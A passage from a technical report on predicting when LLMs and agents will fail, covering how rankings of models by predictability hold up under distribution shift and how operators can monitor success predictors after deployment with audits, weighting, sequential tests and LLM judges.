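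Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the experiment 14 times with different training data or withheld tasks. The method certified no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the targets. Every threshold it certified met both targets on familiar tasks. A common alternative always produced a threshold, but met its false-alarm target on familiar tasks in only 57–71% of runs.

On unseen tasks, thresholds certified by Learn then Test met the false-alarm target in 40–86% of runs and the early-detection target in 57–90%. These percentages are rough because they come from ten or fewer certified runs for most targets. The alternative did worse, meeting its false-alarm target in no more than 21% of runs. Neither method has a guarantee on unseen tasks, because the statistical guarantee requires the calibration runs and the new runs to come from the same mix of tasks. Refusing to certify a threshold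 therefore protects operators from a probe that is too weak for familiar tasks, but does not warn them when the tasks have changed.

Even if both targets hold, the meaning of an alarm depends on how often the robot fails. With a failure rate $\pi$, a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ and an early-detection rate of at least $\beta$, the chance that an alarm signals a real failure is at least

$$\frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta+(1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

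For $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.6$, this minimum is 56% if the robot fails in 30% of its runs, but only 25% if it fails in 10%. An operator who moves the robot to easier tasks should therefore expect a larger share of the alarms to be false, even if the probe works as well as before.

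## Whether the most predictable model stays the most predictable

Predictors usually lose accuracy when the tasks change, but this doesn't by itself rule out choosing a model by its offline predictability. If every model's failures become harder to predict by about the same amount, the model that was easiest to predict on the benchmark will still be the easiest to predict in use. The argument for choosing this way needs four premises:

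1. The model's lead on the benchmark is too large to be luck.
2. The lead belongs to the model, so it would also appear with other predictors.
3. Models keep their order when the requests change.
4. The acceptance threshold chosen on benchmark data still gives the promised error rate.

An operator can test the first two on benchmark data, but the last two need outcomes from the new setting. ADeLe, the demand-based method, offers the best evidence on how models rank by predictability, because Zhou and colleagues published AUROCs for the same 15 LLMs with three predictors on the random split, new tasks and new benchmarks. They did not report how well the ranking carried over, so the rank correlations below were calculated for this report from the rounded figures in their tables. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the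 other.

### How much of a lead is luck

Picking the model with the highest score favours models that were lucky on that test, which statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose two models both have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each is equally likely to score 0.78 or 0.82 on a benchmark. At least one scores 0.82 in three cases out of four, so the winner's score averages 0.81. On new data the winner will average 0.80, even if the requests are of the same kind.

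The effect grows with the number of candidates. If a model gets 70% of 500 test questions right, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02. If 15 such models all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and the sampling errors in their measured AUROCs were independent, the top model would on average score about 0.835 and lead the runner-up by about 0.01.

GPT-4o's lead in ADeLe is hardly larger than that, but it rests on far more data. On the random split, the demand-based predictor had an AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o and 0.870 for Llama-3.1-405B, which came second. With 16,108 questions, the standard error of this difference is about 0.004, so chance variation between questions is unlikely to explain it. With 500 questions, the standard error would be about 0.02, too large to tell which model was more predictable. Both standard errors treat the questions as independent, but the questions come from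 only 20 benchmarks, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Rankings by calibration seem to need more data than rankings by accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for LLMs that moderate content, ranks five LLMs on seven sets of 200 items. With random samples of 50 items per set, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.992 for F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) and 0.872 for expected calibration error (ECE). With five models, swapping two that are next to each other in the ranking lowers the correlation to 0.9, so a typical sample put at least one pair in the wrong order by ECE. Independent samples would probably agree less with the full ranking, because these samples were drawn from the same items it used.

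### A property of the model or of the pair

On the random split, all three predictors ranked GPT-4o as the most predictable LLM, and their rankings of the 15 LLMs correlated with one another at 0.94 to 0.98, so predictability there seemed to depend mainly on the LLM. On new benchmarks, this agreement mostly disappeared. The demand-based ranking correlated at 0.69 with the ranking from the fine-tuned Llama and at −0.24 with the one from word embeddings. GPT-4o stayed first with the demand ratings and the fine-tuned Llama but fell to 14th with the embeddings.

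The embeddings are a weak predictor, so it would be unfair to judge GPT-4o's lead by them alone. The supplement to the *Nature* paper has results for six more demand-based predictors, including one with only six scales, one that uses logistic regression and one that covers all the LLMs together. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o was the most predictable LLM on new benchmarks with all six. These results are not independent, because the predictors share the same questions and ratings, but they show that GPT-4o's lead doesn't depend on one particular way of turning ratings into probabilities.

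GPT-4o's results may be easier to predict partly because of how the researchers cleaned the questions. They checked that two LLM graders agreed about GPT-4o's answers, but did not do this for the other 14 LLMs. GPT-4o's results may therefore contain fewer marking errors, which would make them easier to predict.

Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy also varied between benchmarks, from 27% on the chemistry collection ChemLLMBench to 99% on date arithmetic. A predictor can use these differences only on benchmarks it can identify, which may be why GPT-4o was so predictable offline with word embeddings but so unpredictable afterwards.

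In *PredictaBoard*, the leading pairs of LLM and predictor also changed on the new benchmark, but the ranking depended on the required accuracy even on the original questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues show two pairs, one with the larger predictably valid region at a required accuracy of 0.8 and the other at 0.9. The accuracy-rejection curve for the most accurate version of GPT-4o also varied substantially with the choice of predictor. An operator therefore has to choose a predictor and an acceptable error rate before comparing models by predictability.

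The best predictor for a single LLM can also differ between similar sets of questions. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) describes ways to correct the confidence of the LLM Qwen3-8B by grouping questions. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, grouping by features of the LLM's written reasoning gave a Brier score of 0.174, compared with 0.185 for grouping by topic (lower is better). On PopQA, another factual set, grouping by topic did better, scoring 0.114 compared with 0.126. If an operator ranks LLMs by predictability using only one predictor, the ranking therefore partly reflects how well that predictor suits each LLM.

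*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) measured 20 LLMs' confidence in their own answers and their performance on six benchmarks. It concludes that there is no sign of self-knowledge specific to each LLM. If that is right, when an LLM's confidence predicts its success unusually well on one benchmark, this may be due more to the questions than to the LLM knowing its own limits.

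### Whether models keep their order

The table shows how closely the order of the 15 LLMs on the random split matched their order on the two harder tests.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with new tasks | Rank correlation with new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Word embeddings | 0.95 | −0.79 |

The order of the LLMs by predictability hardly changed on new tasks from familiar benchmarks, whichever predictor was used. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings gave the highest AUROCs, but the fine-tuned Llama preserved the order better. With word embeddings, the order nearly reversed on new benchmarks, even though it had carried over almost perfectly to new tasks. A successful test on withheld tasks is therefore weak evidence that a ranking will hold after a larger change.

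The sample is small, with fifteen LLMs from only three families. Even if the LLMs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to 0.8 for the 0.48 and from about 0.5 to 0.9 for the 0.81. The difference between these two predictors may be due to chance, but the reversal with word embeddings is probably too strong to be.

These are the AUROCs with the demand-based predictor for nine of the LLMs, with their ranks among all 15 in brackets:

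| LLM | Random split | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.882 (1) | 0.852 (1) | 0.826 (1) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.870 (2) | 0.843 (2) | 0.818 (2) |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 0.860 (joint 3) | 0.834 (4) | 0.804 (3) |
| o1-mini | 0.860 (joint 3) | 0.837 (3) | 0.728 (7) |
| o1 | 0.853 (5) | 0.811 (6) | 0.710 (10) |
| DeepSeek 32B | 0.841 (6) | 0.812 (5) | 0.703 (12) |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.820 (8) | 0.799 (8) | 0.786 (4) |
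| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 (joint 9) | 0.791 (10) | 0.778 (5) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.811 (11) | 0.795 (9) | 0.776 (6) |

Someone using the random split to choose the more predictable model would have picked o1 over Llama-3.2-11B (0.853 to 0.820), but o1 was less predictable on new benchmarks (0.710 to 0.786). The same reversal occurred with the fine-tuned Llama and word-embedding predictors, so it doesn't come from a quirk of one predictor.

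With the demand-based predictor, 31 of the 103 pairs of LLMs with different AUROCs on the random split swapped places on new benchmarks. In 25 of those 31 pairs, only one LLM was a reasoning model, meaning one that reasons at length before answering (o1, o1-mini or one of the four from DeepSeek). The reasoning models' AUROCs fell by 0.08 to 0.14, compared with 0.03 to 0.09 for the other nine LLMs. Among those nine, the order on new benchmarks had a correlation of 0.93 with the order on the random split.

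The shortage of very hard questions can't explain the whole pattern, because a small DeepSeek model that answered 56% of the questions correctly lost 0.14, while GPT-4o, which answered 71% correctly, lost 0.06. Something about reasoning models probably makes their success harder to predict on unfamiliar questions. In the probe experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, longer reasoning also made success harder to predict, though on familiar kinds of question. Most leading models now reason at length, so the stable order among the nine older-style LLMs is only weak evidence that the order will be stable among leading models.

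### Separating predictability from accuracy

Ranking LLMs by predictability could just rank them by accuracy. In *PredictaBoard*, every LLM-predictor pair with a high AUROC used an accurate LLM, but among the more accurate and predictable LLMs, higher accuracy went with lower AUROC. Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that for LLMs with low accuracy, no predictor did better than always predicting the LLM's average success rate.

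In ADeLe, the demand-based predictor's AUROCs had a rank correlation of 0.84 with LLM accuracy on the random split but only 0.12 on new benchmarks, where more accurate LLMs were no longer much easier to predict.

One can adjust for this by removing the part of each predictability ranking that accuracy explains and comparing what remains. The correlation between the random split and new benchmarks is then about 0.71 for the demand ratings, 0.72 for the fine-tuned Llama and −0.35 for the word embeddings. Controlling for accuracy therefore strengthens the case for the demand-based ranking. Among equally accurate LLMs, those that were more predictable on the random split tended to remain so on new benchmarks, at least with the two better predictors. These figures are rough because they cover only 15 LLMs, and the accuracies come from the same questions as the AUROCs.

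Studies of calibration methods are less encouraging. *MVC-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for medical models that interpret images and text. It ranks methods for correcting the models' confidence, first on familiar data and then on outside datasets with different patients, equipment and rates of disease. Across 30 such comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06. Seventeen of the correlations were negative and 13 were positive, but none was significantly positive. Correlations between rankings of only a few methods are rarely significant, but an average this close to zero suggests that the original ranking was nearly useless for choosing a method. Because the benchmark compared methods rather than models, it is more direct evidence for caution in choosing a predictor than in choosing an LLM.

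### What choosing on old data can cost

The clearest measurements of what an operator loses by choosing a model on old data concern harmful answers. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, used recorded answers from 44 LLMs to 393 harmful requests in seven categories, one of which is copyright. They measured the cost as follows:

1. Divide the requests into five parts.
2. Choose the LLM with the lowest share of harmful answers on four of the parts.
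3. Measure its share of harmful answers on the fifth.
4. Subtract the share for the LLM that did best on the fifth part, which an operator could identify only with hindsight.

When the requests were split into five parts at random, the average loss was 0.003 for a choice between two LLMs and 0.030 for a choice among all 44. When the fifth part contained only categories absent from the other four, the losses were 0.045 and 0.113. The losses with random splits are a winner's curse, because only the requests the LLMs received had changed. The much larger losses with withheld categories suggest that the LLMs' ranking depends on the kind of request.

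The 0.113 means that the chosen LLM gave harmful answers to 11.3% of the new requests, while in every part at least one of the 44 LLMs gave none. That figure depends heavily on the judge. It counts an answer as harmful if either of two LLM judges flagged it, and with one of those judges alone it was only 0.012. The result for two LLMs depends less on the judge, since the corresponding figure was at least ten times higher with withheld categories under either one. But much of that result came from the copyright requests. Without them, the difference between the two kinds of test fell from 0.041 to 0.011.

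Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the two-model comparison on six other collections. The table gives the cost as extra harmful answers per 1,000 requests.

| Collection | LLMs | Random parts | Withheld categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (the 393 requests) | 44 | 2.6 | 45.4 |
| SORRY-Bench | 43 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 87 | 0.2 | 5.3 |
| HarmBench | 19 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| XSTest, HELM version | 44 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
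| SimpleSafetyTests | 44 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| XSTest, separate release | 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Only the first three differences have a 95% interval entirely above zero, and the difference is by far the largest for the original collection. In three of the other four, some LLMs gave no harmful answers, which leaves little room for a bad choice. On a separate benchmark of 20 LLMs for routing, choosing the best model on old data caused no loss, even with whole datasets withheld, as one would expect when one model leads by a wide margin on every kind of task.

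These results show that a choice that looks safe on a random split can be much worse on new categories. They measure harm rather than predictability, so they don't show how often the most predictable model loses its lead. However, a harm rate is a simple average that needs no predictor, while a predictability score also depends on the predictor's errors, so there is no obvious reason to expect predictability scores to be more stable than harm rates.

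### When the old threshold fails

A model that stays first in AUROC may still exceed an operator's error limit, because AUROC does not measure selective risk, the error rate among accepted requests. Suppose two deployed models each receive 1,000 requests, and the predictor accepts 500 for each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among accepted requests | 400 of 500 | 475 of 500 |
| Successes among rejected requests, if attempted | 50 of 500 | 350 of 500 |
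| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Selective risk | 20% | 5% |

Model A is more predictable by AUROC because its rejected requests nearly always fail. But the operator mainly suffers from failures among accepted requests, and model A has four times as many of those as the other model.

ADeLe's tables don't include selective risk, but they show that good ranking doesn't guarantee good calibration. With the demand-based predictor, GPT-4o had the highest AUROC of the 15 LLMs on new benchmarks but also the highest ECE, at 0.058, up from 0.014 on the random split. o1 had fallen to tenth by AUROC but had the second-lowest ECE, at 0.015. Which of the two is more predictable depends on whether the operator needs a ranking or reliable probabilities.

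*SCOPE* (2026) describes a method for LLM judges, which compare two answers and pick the better one. The judge declines comparisons whose uncertainty is above a fixed threshold, set so that no more than 10% of its decisions are wrong. In experiments, the limit held when the threshold came from the same benchmark or one of similar difficulty. When it came from an easier benchmark, up to 20% of the decisions on harder ones were wrong. When it came from a harder benchmark, only 3.5% to 6.7% of the decisions on easier ones were wrong, so the judge was declining comparisons it could have made.

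*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) found a similar problem with uncertainty intervals. It estimates LLMs' ratings on an Elo-type scale from LLM judges' decisions. For five judges, applying the rating formula to two new collections of comparisons barely increased the average error, from 23.0 to 23.9 points on one and from 32.0 to 32.3 on the other. But intervals meant to contain the true rating 90% of the time did so only 71% and 82% of the time.

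### Whether refitting restores the lead

A defender of choosing the model that is most predictable offline could reply that the operator can refit the predictor on local data. On this view, the benchmark identifies a model whose failures follow a pattern that a predictor can learn. If that model becomes less predictable than others on new benchmarks, refitting the predictor on a few examples from the new setting may be enough to restore its lead.

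ADeLe gives this reply some support. o1 is again more predictable than Llama-3.2-11B on the random split, which resembles refitting on plenty of local data. The predictor therefore needed examples from the new benchmarks, and o1's failures there were not inherently harder to predict. However, the predictor had about 14,500 marked answers for each LLM, far more than most operators would have for a new kind of work. Some of the improvement may come from recognising which benchmark a question belongs to, which would not help an operator whose requests are all of one kind.

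Thresholds and intervals may need much less than a full refit. In the study of Elo-type ratings, recalculating only the width of the intervals from local human judgements raised coverage from 71% to 94% and from 82% to 95%. This restores the stated reliability but doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it can't bring back a lead in ranking.

Refitting also weakens the original reason for the choice. The operator can find out whether the favoured model is again the most predictable only by running the other candidates on the same local requests and marking their answers too. With those results, choosing by local performance makes more sense than choosing by the old benchmark. Offline predictability could still help the operator decide which models to test. An operator who refits the predictor for the favoured model alone can learn whether that model is good enough, but not whether it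 is the best choice.

The most predictable model can keep its lead while becoming harder to predict. With the fine-tuned Llama as predictor, GPT-4o was the most predictable LLM on both the random split and new benchmarks, but its AUROC fell from 0.88 on the random split to 0.74 on the new benchmarks. A model can also lose its lead and remain useful. If its selective risk rises from 5% to 8% while a rival's falls from 6% to 4%, the rival takes the lead, but both still meet a 10% limit.

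A model can remain more predictable than its rival and still become the wrong choice. This happened in the running example when hard requests rose to 60% of the total, because the predictable model then left so much of the work to a person. Similarly, Llama-3.2-11B was more predictable than o1 on new benchmarks, but o1 answered 84% of all the questions correctly and Llama only 46%. An operator who can tolerate failures on one request in five could give o1 every request in that mix without using a predictor.

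## Checking a predictor after deployment

The only way for an operator to find out whether a predictor is still accurate is to compare its predictions with the outcomes of current requests. But outcomes often arrive late or not at all, and the operator's use of the predictor affects which ones arrive.

No standard procedure exists yet. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They list gaps in current practice, including a lack of trusted standards for monitoring methods, but do not recommend a method. Published accounts of companies monitoring success predictors in production are also scarce. The following scheme therefore combines techniques that researchers developed mostly for other kinds of deployed model:

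1. Before anyone knows the outcome, record the request, the predicted probability, the versions of the predictor and the subject model, the acceptance threshold and the action taken.
2. Draw a random number to decide whether to audit the request, and record the probability of choosing it.
3. Find out whether the model succeeded, and record who or what judged it and when.
4. After a fixed waiting period, calculate coverage, selective risk and the success rate at each level of predicted probability.
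5. Compare the results with limits chosen in advance, using a test that allows for repeated checks.
6. If the results exceed a limit, find out what changed before choosing a permanent repair.

The operator has to log each prediction when it is made, because a later recalculation might use a newer predictor or information that wasn't available when the request came in. For an agent, the operator also has to log the scaffold's version and, if the predictor updates its estimate during the run, the step at which the estimate triggered a decision. Rao and colleagues report that organisations have trouble combining logs from the many machines behind one AI system, so each request needs an identifier that every machine records.

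### Late and faulty outcomes

Outcomes can come from users, automatic tests or reviewers. Complaints are the easiest to collect, but the users who complain are not a random sample. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that people also tend to ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Complaints can alert an operator to a problem quickly, but estimating a failure rate requires outcomes from randomly chosen requests.

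Delay causes a similar bias if the operator learns of failures sooner than successes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong. After one day, users have reported 40 of the failures and confirmed 190 of the successes, so the apparent failure rate is 40 / 230, or 17%. Once all the outcomes are in, the rate is 5%. The operator can avoid this error by grouping requests by the date of the prediction and waiting equally long for each group. Requests that still have no outcome need a follow-up, because an operator who leaves them out is assuming that they failed as often as the rest.

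Reviewers make mistakes too. If the true failure rate is $f$, and reviewers catch a share $s$ of the failures but also wrongly fail a share $w$ of the correct answers, they report a failure rate of

$$r=sf+w(1-f),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad f=\frac{r-w}{s-w}.$$

If 5% of answers are failures ($f$), 80% of failures are reported ($s$) and 5% of successes are wrongly reported as failures ($w$), the reported failure rate is 8.75%, and more than half of the reported failures are really successes. The operator can estimate $s$ and $w$ by including some answers already known to be right or wrong among those being checked. $w$ can be much higher than 5%, since maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of changes that their projects had once merged.

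### Auditing rejected requests

When a predictor rejects a request and a person does the task instead, nobody learns whether the model would have succeeded. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It can hide a large change in the model. In the running example, the new model version was much better at hard requests, but the predictor still rejected them, so an operator who looked only at accepted requests would not notice the improvement.

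To check the requests a predictor rejects, the operator can run the model on a random sample of them anyway. A person still does the real task, and the operator compares the model's answer with the person's. An agent can work on a copy of the files. If a task requires the agent to make a payment or move a robot, the operator may have to use a simulation or leave such requests out. The results don't apply to any requests left out.

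Auditing rejected requests at a higher rate than accepted ones gives more information about them, but it also over-represents them in the sample. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this. If $\pi_i$ is the chance of auditing request $i$, and $A_i$ is 1 if the operator audits it and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate over all $N$ requests is

$$\widehat F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{A_i}{\pi_i}(1-y_i).$$

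A request with a 5% chance of an audit therefore counts as 20 requests. Suppose the predictable model from the running example receives 10,000 requests:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of an audit | 5% | 20% |
| Audited requests | 400 | 400 |
| Failures found | 20 | 280 |
| Weight of each | 20 | 5 |
| Estimated failures | 400 | 1,400 |

The estimate is 1,800 failures in 10,000 requests, or 18%, which is correct for a model that succeeds 82% of the time. Without the weights, the estimated failure rate would be 300 out of 800, or 37.5%.

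The same weights work for the Brier score, calibration and AUROC. Using only outcomes from accepted requests would give an AUROC of 0.5 here, because the predictor gave all of those requests the same probability. Every request needs some chance of an audit, but very small chances make the estimate unstable. At a 0.1% chance, one audited failure would count as 1,000 failures.

### How many outcomes to collect

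To estimate a failure rate of about $f$ to within $d$ on either side, with 95% confidence, an operator needs roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,f(1-f)}{d^2}$$

outcomes. For a failure rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, this is 456 accepted requests. Halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many, or 1,825. If the failure rate is 10%, a margin of 2 points takes 864.

The operator needs another 456 audited outcomes for each user group or type of task that requires its own estimate. If the system accepts 800 requests a day and the operator audits 5% of them, that yields 40 outcomes a day, so an overall estimate takes about 11 days. Separate estimates for eight equally common types of task take about three months, and by then the operator may have switched to a new model. If a group makes up only 2% of requests, a random sample of 456 will contain about nine of them. The operator can solve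 this by auditing that group at a higher rate, as long as the overall estimate is weighted to correct for the different audit rates.

The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent, which they usually aren't when one user sends many similar requests. If each user in the sample contributes ten requests and the outcomes for a single user have a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 456 answers to about 870. Spreading the audits over more users takes less work than marking the extra answers.

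### Why repeated checks need a different test

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single check of the data. If an operator tested each week's outcomes separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 93%, even if nothing had changed.

Checking a predictor repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. The increase is smaller when each check uses all the outcomes collected so far, because the checks overlap, but it can still be large. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated six equally good models and compared them 200 times as results came in. Ordinary tests at the 5% level wrongly ranked some model above another in 30% to 51% of runs, compared with 1.6% for a test designed for continuous checking. With a single planned check, the ordinary tests were wrong in less than 4% of runs.

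Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a test that an operator can check after every outcome. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t > U_0+\varepsilon.$$

Here $U_0$ is an upper bound on the failure rate in the original test data, $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average failure rate in use after $t$ outcomes, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase the operator will tolerate. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a chosen probability. If the average failure rate never rises by more than $\varepsilon$, the chance of ever having a false alarm stays below a chosen limit such as 5%. This holds however the requests change. The method can use outcomes that arrive in delayed batches.

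The guarantee makes alarms slower. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas' simulations, $U_0$ was about 2.5 points above the error rate measured on 1,000 test results, and the tolerance added another 5 points. With the same margins, an operator who measured a 5% failure rate offline would get no alarm until the lower bound $L_t$ passed 12.5%. An operator who has promised users a failure rate of at most 10% can instead compare $L_t$ with 10% directly.

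A long period of good results also delays the alarm, because the test tracks the average since deployment. Suppose the failure rate is 5% for the first 10,000 outcomes and then jumps to 20%. The average takes more than 1,500 further outcomes to pass 7%, and the lower bound takes even longer.

The operator can react faster by starting a new test at every outcome and raising an alarm as soon as any test does. This weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false-alarm chance of $\delta$, the average time to a false alarm is at least $1/\delta$ outcomes. With $\delta=5\%$, the guaranteed average is only 20 outcomes, so an operator who wants at least 10,000 has to set $\delta$ to 0.01%.

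The test can track any bounded error measure, but selective risk is a better basis for an alarm than the Brier score, which can rise just because the mix of requests has changed.

### Letting an AI judge mark some answers

An LLM can mark far more answers than people can, but it makes its own mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small human-marked sample to correct the judge. If $\tilde f$ is 1 when the judge finds a failure and $f$ is 1 when a person does, the basic estimate is

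$$\widehat F=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\tilde f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f_i-\tilde f_i\bigr),$$

where the judge alone marks $M$ answers, and both the judge and a person mark another $n$. Suppose the judge finds failures in 7% of the large set. In the small set, it finds failures in 7.5% of answers and people find them in 5.5%. The judge is too strict by 2 points, so the corrected estimate is 5%.

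The correction works on average even with a bad judge, but it then saves little human work. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites an earlier result that such a correction saves at most half the human marks if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks. This limit matters most to operators of the strongest models, who may have no better model to use as a judge.

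Using a judge saved a modest amount of time in Zhang and colleagues' own test. They monitored a small model that answered questions, with one correctly marked answer and 15 judge-marked answers at each step, and introduced harder questions from step 200. The true average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the judge and about step 530 without it. The choice of judge made a larger difference. The average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small open model. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and allowing fewer false alarms would have delayed the alarms further.

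### Checks that need no outcomes

If outcomes are too slow or too expensive to collect, an operator can try to estimate accuracy from requests whose answers haven't been marked. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called average thresholded confidence. The operator finds the confidence cutoff at which the share of benchmark questions above it equals the model's accuracy on the benchmark. The share of new requests above the same cutoff is the estimate of the model's accuracy on those requests. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated. For example, if a model got 820 of 1,000 benchmark questions right, the operator sets the cutoff so that 820 of the questions have confidence scores above it. If only 700 of 1,000 new requests have scores above that cutoff, the estimated accuracy is 70%.

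In tests with image and text classifiers, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Results for language models are mixed. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 12 methods on ten datasets in a benchmark called AEBench, using the small and now obsolete Llama 3 8B. On familiar data, these were the average errors of four methods:

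| Method | Error in estimated performance |
|---|---|
| Average of the model's confidence | 28.7 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.4 points |
| Assume performance has not changed | 3.5 points |
| Linear regression on an uncertainty score | 3.4 points |

Assuming that accuracy has not changed is hard to beat on familiar data, so unfamiliar data provide a more useful test. Llama answered 86% of the questions correctly in CosmosQA, a reading test, but only 61% in both MMLU and a set of tasks about summaries. Of the methods fitted to CosmosQA, average thresholded confidence did best on MMLU, estimating accuracy to within 3.7 points although it had fallen by 24. On the summary tasks, the best method was wrong by 24.9 points, about the same as assuming no change. An operator would need marked answers to identify the best method for each pair of datasets and to know whether to trust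 its estimate.

Checking whether accuracy has dropped by more than a set margin may be easier than estimating the accuracy itself. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) fits a logistic regression that estimates the chance of a correct answer from 12 features of the model's output, such as the probability of its top option. The filter averages these estimates over the test data and over users' data, then tests whether the average for users' data is lower by more than the margin. It either approves the model or returns "inconclusive".

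On satellite images of land use, the filter worked well when accuracy on the new images differed by more than 3 points. Accuracy was more than 3 points lower in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 experiments, and the filter never approved the model in those experiments. When accuracy was more than 3 points higher, it approved the model over 80% of the time. It made some errors when the difference was smaller.

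However, the filter's regression is itself a success predictor. If it becomes overconfident on users' requests, the average of its estimates will be too high. Pouget and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee anything about wrong approvals without knowing how well calibrated the estimates are on users' data. They recommend periodically collecting a small marked sample and adjusting the margin. Suppose the filter estimates accuracy at 85% on the test data and 72% on users' data, while marked answers show 80% and 60%. The filter overestimates accuracy by 5 points on the test data and 12 on users' data, so a margin of 5 points becomes 5 + 5 − 12 = −2. It should then approve the model only if the estimate for users' data is at least 2 points higher than the estimate for the test data.

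### Alarms without outcomes

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to unlabeled data. A second model estimates how large the first model's error is on each case. Using labeled data, the researchers choose a cutoff that flags as many large errors as possible while keeping wrong flags below 20%. After deployment, the test raises an alarm if the share of flagged cases rises too far.

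The method can work even when the second model is quite inaccurate, because that model only has to separate large errors from small ones. In experiments with artificial changes to four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. When the estimated errors were used directly in the original test, it detected 67% of the harmful changes, and 41% of its alarms were false.

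Natural changes were harder to detect. Amoukou and colleagues trained models to predict income from US census data for one state in 2014, then applied them to other states and years. The method detected only 48% of the harmful changes, but only 2% of its alarms were false. An operator could take an alarm seriously, but the lack of one wouldn't mean that nothing was wrong.

The method's guarantee has the same limitation. It limits false alarms as long as wrong flags don't become more common in use, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a harmful change. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a different approach based on disagreement between models, but its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the change.

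### Why no label-free check can catch everything

A label-free check may be unable to detect a conditional shift. When the success rate on easy-looking requests fell from 95% to 80% in the running example, the requests looked the same as before, and the model's answers and confidence might have too. If so, the check would give the same accuracy estimate before and after the change. True accuracy fell from 82% to 70%, so that estimate would be wrong by at least 6 points either before or after the change.

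Even when the requests visibly change, the right accuracy estimate depends on why they changed. Garg and colleagues prove that unmarked data can determine a model's accuracy only if we make assumptions about the kind of change. A version of their argument applies to success predictors. Suppose half of a benchmark's requests are short and half are long, and the model succeeds on 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones. In use, only 40% are short. If the success rate for each length has stayed the same, accuracy is 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 50% = 66%.

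But perhaps failures have become more common for another reason, while the mix of lengths among successes and among failures has stayed the same. On the benchmark, 64% of successes and 17% of failures were short. With that mix, accuracy would have to be 49% for 40% of all requests to be short. Both explanations fit the benchmark results and the new requests exactly. Marking a few dozen answers to short requests would probably show which is right, because the success rate on short requests is 90% under the first explanation and 79% under the second.

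Label-free checks can run on every request, and a sudden change in their results is a good reason to collect more outcomes by raising the audit rate. But the operator also needs some random audits when these checks show no change, because a conditional shift is easiest to miss then.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

Participants in the NIST workshops noted a lack of guidance on responding to incidents, and Rao and colleagues quote one who found it unclear what the plan is once monitoring detects an anomaly. For a success predictor, the right response depends mostly on whether the predictions still rank requests correctly:

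| What the audits show | Response |
|---|---|
| Coverage has fallen, but success rates still match the predictions | Keep the predictor, but check whether another model now suits the requests better |
| Predictions are too high or too low throughout, but the ranking holds | Recalibrate |
| High and low predictions succeed about equally often | Refit the predictor on current requests, and stop using it in the meantime |
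| Too many accepted requests fail, but few with the highest predictions do | Raise the threshold until a repair is ready |
| Too many requests fail even at the highest predictions | Withdraw the predictor |
| Rejected requests succeed more often than predicted | Recalibrate, so that the threshold admits more of them |

Recalibration keeps the ranking and changes the probabilities. A common method fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to fresh outcomes:

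$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

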